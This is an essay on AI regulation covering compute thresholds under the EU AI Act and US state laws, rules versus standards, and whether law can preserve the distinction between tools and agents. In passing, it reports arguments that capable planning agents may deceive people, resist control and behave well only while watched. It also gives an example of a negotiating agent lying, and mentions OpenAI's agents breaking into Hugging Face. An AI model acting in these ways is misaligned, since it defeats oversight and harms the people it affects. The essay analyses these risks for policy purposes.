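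Whether a law requires both triggers or accepts either can make a large difference. Suppose there are 20 dangerous models and 200 harmless ones. The compute threshold misses 30% of the dangerous models and wrongly covers 10% of the harmless ones, while the capability test misses 20% and wrongly covers 15%. If the errors are unrelated, a law that requires both would miss about nine dangerous models and cover three harmless ones. A law that accepts either would miss about one dangerous model and cover 47 harmless ones. In practice the errors may be related, because the dangerous models that a compute threshold misses are small, and developers and regulators probably test small models less carefully.

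Which rule is better depends on the duty. Making 47 harmless developers send a notification costs little, so an "either" rule suits light duties. Independent audits cost much more, which is a reason to require both conditions before imposing them. Heim and Koessler's proposal of a compute filter followed by a capability test also works as a "both" rule for the strictest duties, since a model must exceed the compute threshold before anyone has to test it.

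Ball and Ramakrishnan mention another combination as a sensible intermediate step. A developer that trained even one model above 10^26 operations would take on duties for all its activities, including its smaller models and internal security. The trigger would still have the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but the duties would extend beyond the model that exceeded the threshold.

The AI Act comes closest to an "either" rule, because the European Commission can also designate models below 10^25 FLOP. That power helps only if somebody tests those models. The EU could require every general-purpose model above 10^23 FLOP to take the cheap first exam that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest. Epoch AI had counted at least 324 models of that size by May 2025, so testing them all at $1,000 each would have cost about $324,000. The results would give the Commission a list of small but capable models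 to examine, but the list would miss specialised models that are good at chemistry and poor at everything else.

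## Should a boundary that technology has eroded still be defended?

An outdated threshold can classify models poorly and still be worth keeping if companies can use it to determine their duties at little expense, or if the alternatives are worse. The EU could keep its threshold of 10^25 FLOP even if it also gave every general-purpose model an inexpensive test.

### What a clear rule saves

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow bases the distinction on when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide a rule's content before people act, while a court or agency decides much of a standard's content afterwards. In an example from Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), a rule on water pollution lists the substances that nobody may release, whereas a standard bans the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court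 to decide later which ones are hazardous.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act contains both a standard, "high-impact capabilities", and a rule, the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which provisionally determines whether a model meets that standard.

Rules take more work to write than standards, because somebody must first study the substances or the models. But lawmakers do that work once, while under a standard every company and official must work out the answer again. People also follow a law more closely when they can easily learn what it requires, so fewer of them give up harmless activities out of caution or start harmful ones by mistake. Kaplow therefore favours rules for activities that happen often, and standards for situations so varied that each one is rare.

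If a rule costs E more to write than a standard and saves s each time somebody applies it, it is worth writing when the number of cases, n, satisfies:

n > E / s

A compute threshold that must be revised every year can still pay for itself if regulators use it to classify enough models. Suppose, with invented costs, that choosing the threshold takes €4 million of extra studies and saves €180,000 on classifying each model. A regulator that has to repeat the studies every year then needs 23 models a year to recover their cost. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 22 new models would pass 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028, so the savings would fall just short of the cost in 2025 and clearly exceed it in 2028.

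Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, doubt that the compute threshold will save regulators effort for long. They wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members are regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project, but the paper states that the views are the authors' own. They credit the threshold with getting the Act started, because the Commission could draw up a first list of models without long arguments over vaguer criteria. But so few companies make such models that the Commission's AI Office should soon be able to judge each model directly. EU merger law, by contrast, permanently needs simple financial thresholds because officials face many mergers from across the economy.

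This objection leaves out the developers below the compute threshold. They also need to know whether the stricter duties apply, and a numerical threshold saves them more work than it saves the developers above it. Without one, the developers of a few hundred models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP would have to compare their models with the most advanced ones to be sure whether the duties applied.

A threshold that may change gives companies less certainty, but Kaplow points out that it still guides them in the meantime, as precise tax codes do even though governments revise them often. He also doubts that the law should protect companies from every change. If a government learns that a product was dangerous all along, exempting those who already sell it encourages companies to invest too much in products that may prove harmful. By this reasoning, if the EU lowered its threshold after finding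 that existing small models could help someone make a weapon, it should not exempt the ones already on sale. Older models could stay exempt if the EU lowered the threshold because better algorithms had made only new models dangerous.

Kaplow's analysis best fits laws that penalise people after they act, which are his main concern. When an official decides before the activity begins, as with a licence, the difference between rules and standards shrinks, because either way the company learns how the law applies before it acts. The European Commission can designate a model before its release, so a standard disrupts planning less there than in a law that companies must interpret alone.

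### Errors that a second look can correct

Transformer's essay, written shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed California's first bill in September 2024, defends using compute thresholds to decide which models to test, much as Heim and Koessler do. The threshold can be crude if only the test results can lead to restrictions, because the developer of a harmless model would at worst have to run the tests.

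The essay addresses "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but the next generation may have. It suggests a threshold above the compute of GPT-4 and below that expected for GPT-5. If tests of the new generation found nothing dangerous, the regulator would raise the threshold again. The exact number would matter little because models tended to arrive in waves of similar compute and ability, with wide gaps between them.

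That gap did not last. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o on Hobbhahn and colleagues' combined score with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a threshold placed just above the previous wave would have missed it. For such cases, Transformer suggests counting reinforcement learning and inference as well, or adding a clause that covers any model as capable as those above the threshold, which it concedes is "a bit of a fudge". The clause would add a standard to a rule, so a developer could no longer tell from the compute figure alone whether the law applied.

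The larger difficulty is that existing laws only partly follow the two-stage design. A European provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP must immediately take on duties to reduce risk and secure the model, and can escape them only "exceptionally". Meyers and colleagues note that it is much easier to put a model into the stricter tier than to take one out, and infer that lawmakers mainly feared missing dangerous models. California's law offers no way out for a developer whose model exceeds 10^26 operations. Its duties are lighter, so mistakes do less harm, but a developer cannot correct them. The filter argument is therefore weaker for the existing compute thresholds than for one that lawmakers could write. They could improve the existing ones without changing the number, for example by releasing a model from the heavier duties once it has passed specified tests.

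### What small companies would face without it

Transformer argues that start-ups would lose most if governments dropped compute thresholds. Critics of the thresholds want regulators to look at what models can do instead, but that would mean testing every new model for dangerous capabilities, which is slow and expensive. Large companies can absorb the cost, but for many start-ups it would be, in the essay's words, "a death knell". Thousands of tests would find very little, since most small models plainly lack these capabilities.

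Since then, researchers have proposed other ways to spare small companies, such as Hobbhahn and colleagues' cheap first exam and Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test. These proposals weaken the argument for using compute, but not for having a threshold, because both set one, at an exam score or a research budget.

The essay also assumes a threshold "that slowly rises over time", so that only a handful of the largest developers have to comply. The EU's threshold has not risen since negotiators agreed on it in 2023. Some start-ups can already afford a training run of that size, and chips are getting cheaper. Someone who wants to protect small companies therefore has good reason both to defend compute thresholds and to want this one raised.

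### Can lawmakers restore a line they have dropped?

Another reason to keep an imperfect boundary is that it took years to agree on, and lawmakers may be unable to agree again. After President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations disappeared from federal rules, and no other federal threshold has replaced it. A European government that wanted to drop the EU's threshold now and replace it later would have to persuade the other governments twice.

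California is a counterexample. The compute threshold in its vetoed bill became law a year later, though with much lighter duties, and then spread to New York and Illinois.

The evidence is thin, since these are only two cases and party politics explains much of the first. But the return of the 10^26 threshold suggests why people keep it. Hooker objected that nobody had explained the choice of that number, but states could copy it without a good explanation. Companies already knew it, and a state that chose the same number spared them a second set of calculations. Much of the threshold's value comes from its use by several governments, so a government that abandons it alone loses more than governments that abandon it together.

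### Below the line, around it and long past it

Meyers and colleagues show where the false sense of security that Governor Newsom feared could arise in Europe. A provider whose general-purpose model is below the systemic-risk tier has no specific duty under the AI Act to monitor it after release or to report serious incidents, even if a system built on the model causes a death. If that system is not high-risk, its provider is the only one that may have to tell the authorities, and it may know little about the model's faults.

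They add that a smaller version of a systemic-risk model probably inherits some of the original's risks, even if its own compute is low. The Commission treats such a version as part of the original when the same provider makes it, but not when another company does.

The law could keep the threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the expensive duties but require every provider of a general-purpose model to report deaths and other serious incidents that it learns of. Removing the threshold would not by itself create this duty. Reporting takes little work when nothing has gone wrong, and the reports would help the Commission notice dangerous models below the threshold.

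Companies may also design their models to stay below the threshold. Under a typical scaling law, reducing a training run from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.9 × 10^24 gives up only about a twentieth of the improvement that a tenfold increase in compute would bring. A developer could accept that loss to avoid the stricter duties. Kaplow acknowledges that precise tax rules can make evasion easier and that some vagueness may therefore be useful. Meyers and colleagues expect companies to spend effort on gaming compute thresholds, but give no example.

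Transformer considers cheating unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. This is a better answer to the worry that developers will hide their compute use than to the worry that they will design models to stay under the threshold, since a developer that really uses 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP has nothing to hide. But that developer gains little, because a model just below the threshold is nearly the same as one just above it, and the Commission can still designate it. Designs that cut compute by a factor of ten matter far more, but developers would adopt those even without a threshold because they save money.

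Old models cause the opposite problem. GPT-4 took about twice the European compute threshold to train, but it no longer resembles the most advanced models. Yet a provider that put a model of that size on the European market before August 2025 and still offers it in August 2027 must by then comply with the stricter duties, persuade the Commission to exempt the model, or withdraw it. Staff who assess such a model have less time for new ones. Meyers and colleagues make the related complaint that companies and officials put their effort into establishing how much compute a model used instead of whether it is dangerous. Neither they nor the threshold's defenders offer figures for the time and effort lost. The problem of old models is also the easiest of the three to fix, since the Commission could exempt a whole class of them after testing a few, or raise the threshold.

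### Should the law avoid naming a technology?

Meyers and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that compute thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should regulate what technology does and let companies choose how to build it. For example, a neutral law would limit a factory's emissions without requiring a particular filter. A compute threshold favours developers who rely on clever use of data or distillation over those who rely on larger training runs, even if the resulting models are equally capable and dangerous.

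They ask the AI Office to reconsider the thresholds and mention the number of users as a simple, neutral substitute, reasoning that risk grows with the number of people exposed. But the number of users is a much better guide to widespread harms such as bias than to catastrophes.

During the 2023 negotiations over the Act, France, Germany, Italy and industry associations used the principle of technology neutrality to oppose a special tier for large models. Ojanen (2025), who analyses nine policy documents on the Act in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, thinks the principle was right but that they misjudged its effect. The original proposal was neutral because it regulated uses, and within two years ChatGPT had shown that one model could have uses nobody had listed. The special rules for general-purpose models departed from neutrality and made the Act less likely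 to go out of date.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "future-proof". A law can be future-proof because it keeps covering new technology, or because it leaves companies free to develop that technology. Technology-neutral wording often serves both aims, but here they diverge. Ojanen cares most about coverage, and adds that AI differs from telecommunications, where the EU first adopted technology neutrality, because a model's size and autonomy affect how risky it is. By contrast, a phone call carries much the same risk over copper wire as over fibre.

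Ojanen has the better argument about whether general-purpose models need their own rules, but he does not show that those rules must begin at a compute threshold. Meyers and colleagues have the better argument on that narrower question. The EU could keep the special tier but use 10^25 FLOP only to decide whose models must be reported and tested, then use the test results to decide any further obligations.

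### A special category for agents

The same principle came up again when EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 and some people proposed a legal category for agentic AI. CIPL's *Recommendations on the Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* advises against it. CIPL, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, is a think tank on data policy, and its report draws on a workshop with organisations and technical experts. It gives three reasons:

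- The Act's definition of an AI system already covers software that acts, because acting involves making a decision.
- A developer might have to assess one product as a model, an agent and a system, and doubts about the definitions would spread to the duties that depend on them.
- A definition based on today's agents would soon go out of date, and could even suggest that the Act does not cover whatever comes next.

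The history of the term "AI agent" supports the last reason. Meyers and colleagues note that it used to mean a fairly narrow program for simple tasks such as managing a calendar or an inbox. A definition from that period would have been nearly useless for systems that write and run their own code.

The first reason is less convincing, because a definition can include agents even if the duties attached to it don't suit them. Meyers and colleagues, who are critical of technology-specific rules, conclude that agents fit neither of the Act's main categories well. An agent is a complete system, but it can have as many uses as a general-purpose model. The deployer chooses its goals, permissions and surroundings, while the Act puts most of the burden on the provider. Their example is an agent that negotiates for its user and could get a better deal by lying. If it lied, it would not be malfunctioning,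 and an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

CIPL itself allows new definitions where they are "demonstrably necessary to address clearly distinct risk profiles". Agents probably do have a clearly distinct risk profile. A system that only gives advice could not have broken into Hugging Face, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, unless a person had carried out its instructions. It is harder to show that a definition of agents is necessary. A law that requires extra checks before software sends a large payment or runs unreviewed code would address the distinct risk without requiring anyone to decide whether the software was an agent.

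### Using the law to create the boundary

Some researchers want the law to preserve the difference between tools and agents, rather than just track it, by stopping companies from building systems that would erase it. They think that companies repeatedly crossing the line is no reason to abandon it, since the law's purpose is to prevent them from doing so.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" as the kind of system they would like companies to build instead. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities, such as a 4% chance that a new drug will damage the liver. The system would have no goals of its own. It could also check an agent's proposed actions and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm.

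This is a research proposal and would not prohibit anything. Bengio proposed a prohibition in an earlier *Science* article, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which argues that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Such an agent chooses actions for their effects far into the future, and deceiving people or resisting their control may help it reach its goal.

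Cohen and colleagues think inspectors are unlikely to detect a dangerous agent by testing the finished system, since a capable agent has a reason to behave well while people are watching. They therefore propose controlling the resources needed to build such agents, along with mandatory reporting. Officials would look for these resources before anyone had used them to build a forbidden agent, much as they watch for the materials of a nuclear weapon.

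Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025), he wants governments to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence, which he defines by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. According to the essay's website, nobody should build systems that are high in all three until people can guarantee that the systems are secure. The table applies this idea to four invented systems.

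| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | High | Low | Low | No |
| Program that designs computer chips by itself | High | Low | High | No |
| Expert chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High | No |
| The same chatbot, with a scaffold that lets it run a company unattended | High | High | High | Yes |

The last two systems use the same model, so the forbidden combination can arise on a customer's computer long after training. Bengio's proposal has a similar weakness. A scaffold could query a Scientist AI for the action most likely to make money, take that action, and repeat the process.

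Aguirre's method of enforcement would apply before that moment. Keep the Future Human proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network and a limit on how fast it may run. It regulates computation because officials can track and verify it, whereas they cannot easily measure intelligence or autonomy. The limit on running speed would also apply to reasoning and scaffolds, which current compute thresholds do not cover.

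He would also count computation much more broadly than the EU does. Under the method on Keep the Future Human, the count for an output includes every computation that could have changed it, including the computation behind any other models that supplied data. The student model described earlier, which counts as about 10^24 FLOP under European rules, would seem to count as about 5.1 × 10^25, because its teacher's training shaped everything it learned. The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input, so a developer might pay people to edit a teacher's examples and argue that the teacher's training no longer counts.

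Below the caps, Aguirre's Keep the Future Human would make developers and operators of highly general, capable and autonomous systems liable for any harm those systems do, even if nobody was careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary liability would still apply to systems in several "safe harbours", such as those that perform below the level of human experts and those trained and run with at most a tenth of the capped compute.

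These proposals replace an eroded boundary with a firmer one, but they rely on measures that also erode. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, a model in the safe harbour will match one at today's cap after about two years, or after about 15 months if it falls sixfold a year. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and Barnett's research suggests that tight limits on compute would not stop much of the progress in algorithms. The cap would still gain time, because developers could not combine better algorithms with more compute.

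### Would competitors respect it?

Countries, like companies, face the pressure Gwern describes from rivals who save time by removing human reviewers. If a government bans capable agents, developers may move abroad, and the country may then have to buy the same agents from foreign firms or face them in a war.

Aguirre answers that each side would accept limits if it could verify that its rivals were keeping to them, and that computation is easier to monitor than software because it needs many specialised chips. This argument is plausible for the largest training runs. It is weaker for agents, because a company can add a scaffold to an existing model without many more chips, and the limit on running speed would have to cover millions of ordinary uses. Verification also helps only governments that already want an agreement.

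Competition is less of an obstacle to limits on use than to limits on development. EU law restricts lorry drivers to nine hours at the wheel on most days. A haulier that obeys does not lose customers to one that drives all night, because the law applies to everyone on the same roads. A country could likewise require a person to approve certain actions by any agent that serves its residents, wherever the developer is based. Local companies would still be slower than foreign ones in markets abroad, but not at home. Such a rule would not prevent a foreign laboratory from building a dangerous agent, which is the case that worries Bengio and Aguirre most.

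### A number and a category age differently

A compute threshold and the distinction between tools and agents have both eroded, but the arguments for defending them are not equally strong.

| | Compute threshold | Tool-agent distinction |
|---|---|---|
| What technical change has done to it | Put old models above it and capable small ones below it | Made the same model either, depending on its scaffold |
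| What a revision requires | Another number | New wording, then new guidance and changes to contracts and products |
| Who must adapt | Mostly a few dozen developers | Possibly hundreds of thousands of businesses |
| What remains useful when it is out of date | A rough list of models to examine | The question of whether a person could have refused the action |

There is a strong case for keeping a compute threshold but a weak one for keeping it at 10^25. Companies can plan around any published figure, and a regulator can apply 10^26 as easily as 10^25. Changing the number does not affect how compute is counted or what duties follow. The main argument against changing a threshold is that several governments share it. That applies to the three American states but hardly at all to the EU, since no other major law uses 10^25. However, the ease of changing the number helps only if someone changes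 it, and the Commission has not done so.

Resetting a category takes more work, and a category may also change without an announcement. Kaplow notes that the law under a standard can shift implicitly from one decision to the next, which makes it harder to predict. Companies that sell medical software have experienced this with the FDA. If a regulator gradually stopped treating rapid clicks as human approval, a business might discover the change only when it was fined.

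One option is to replace the category with a number. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, argues that regulators should look at the sequences of actions agents perform autonomously. A law could set a limit of, say, 50 actions without human review, and the limit could later be changed to 20 or 200. Such a limit would distinguish between the four settings in the server example, which a compute threshold cannot do. But the law would have to define an action. A script that deletes 10,000 files could count as one action or 10,000, and developers would prefer the lower count.

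Kaplow's test of frequency suggests a different solution. There are few frontier models, so officials can examine each one after using a rough number to select them. Agents will make payments, change records and send messages millions of times a day in businesses that cannot commission a legal study of each action. Precise rules would therefore save more for agents than for frontier models. At present, however, the compute threshold is precise and the treatment of agents is vague. A law could require human approval for payments above a fixed sum, or before software permanently deletes customer records, and leave unusual actions to a general duty of care. Regulators could then adjust the sum as easily as a compute threshold, without having to redefine agents each time the technology changed.
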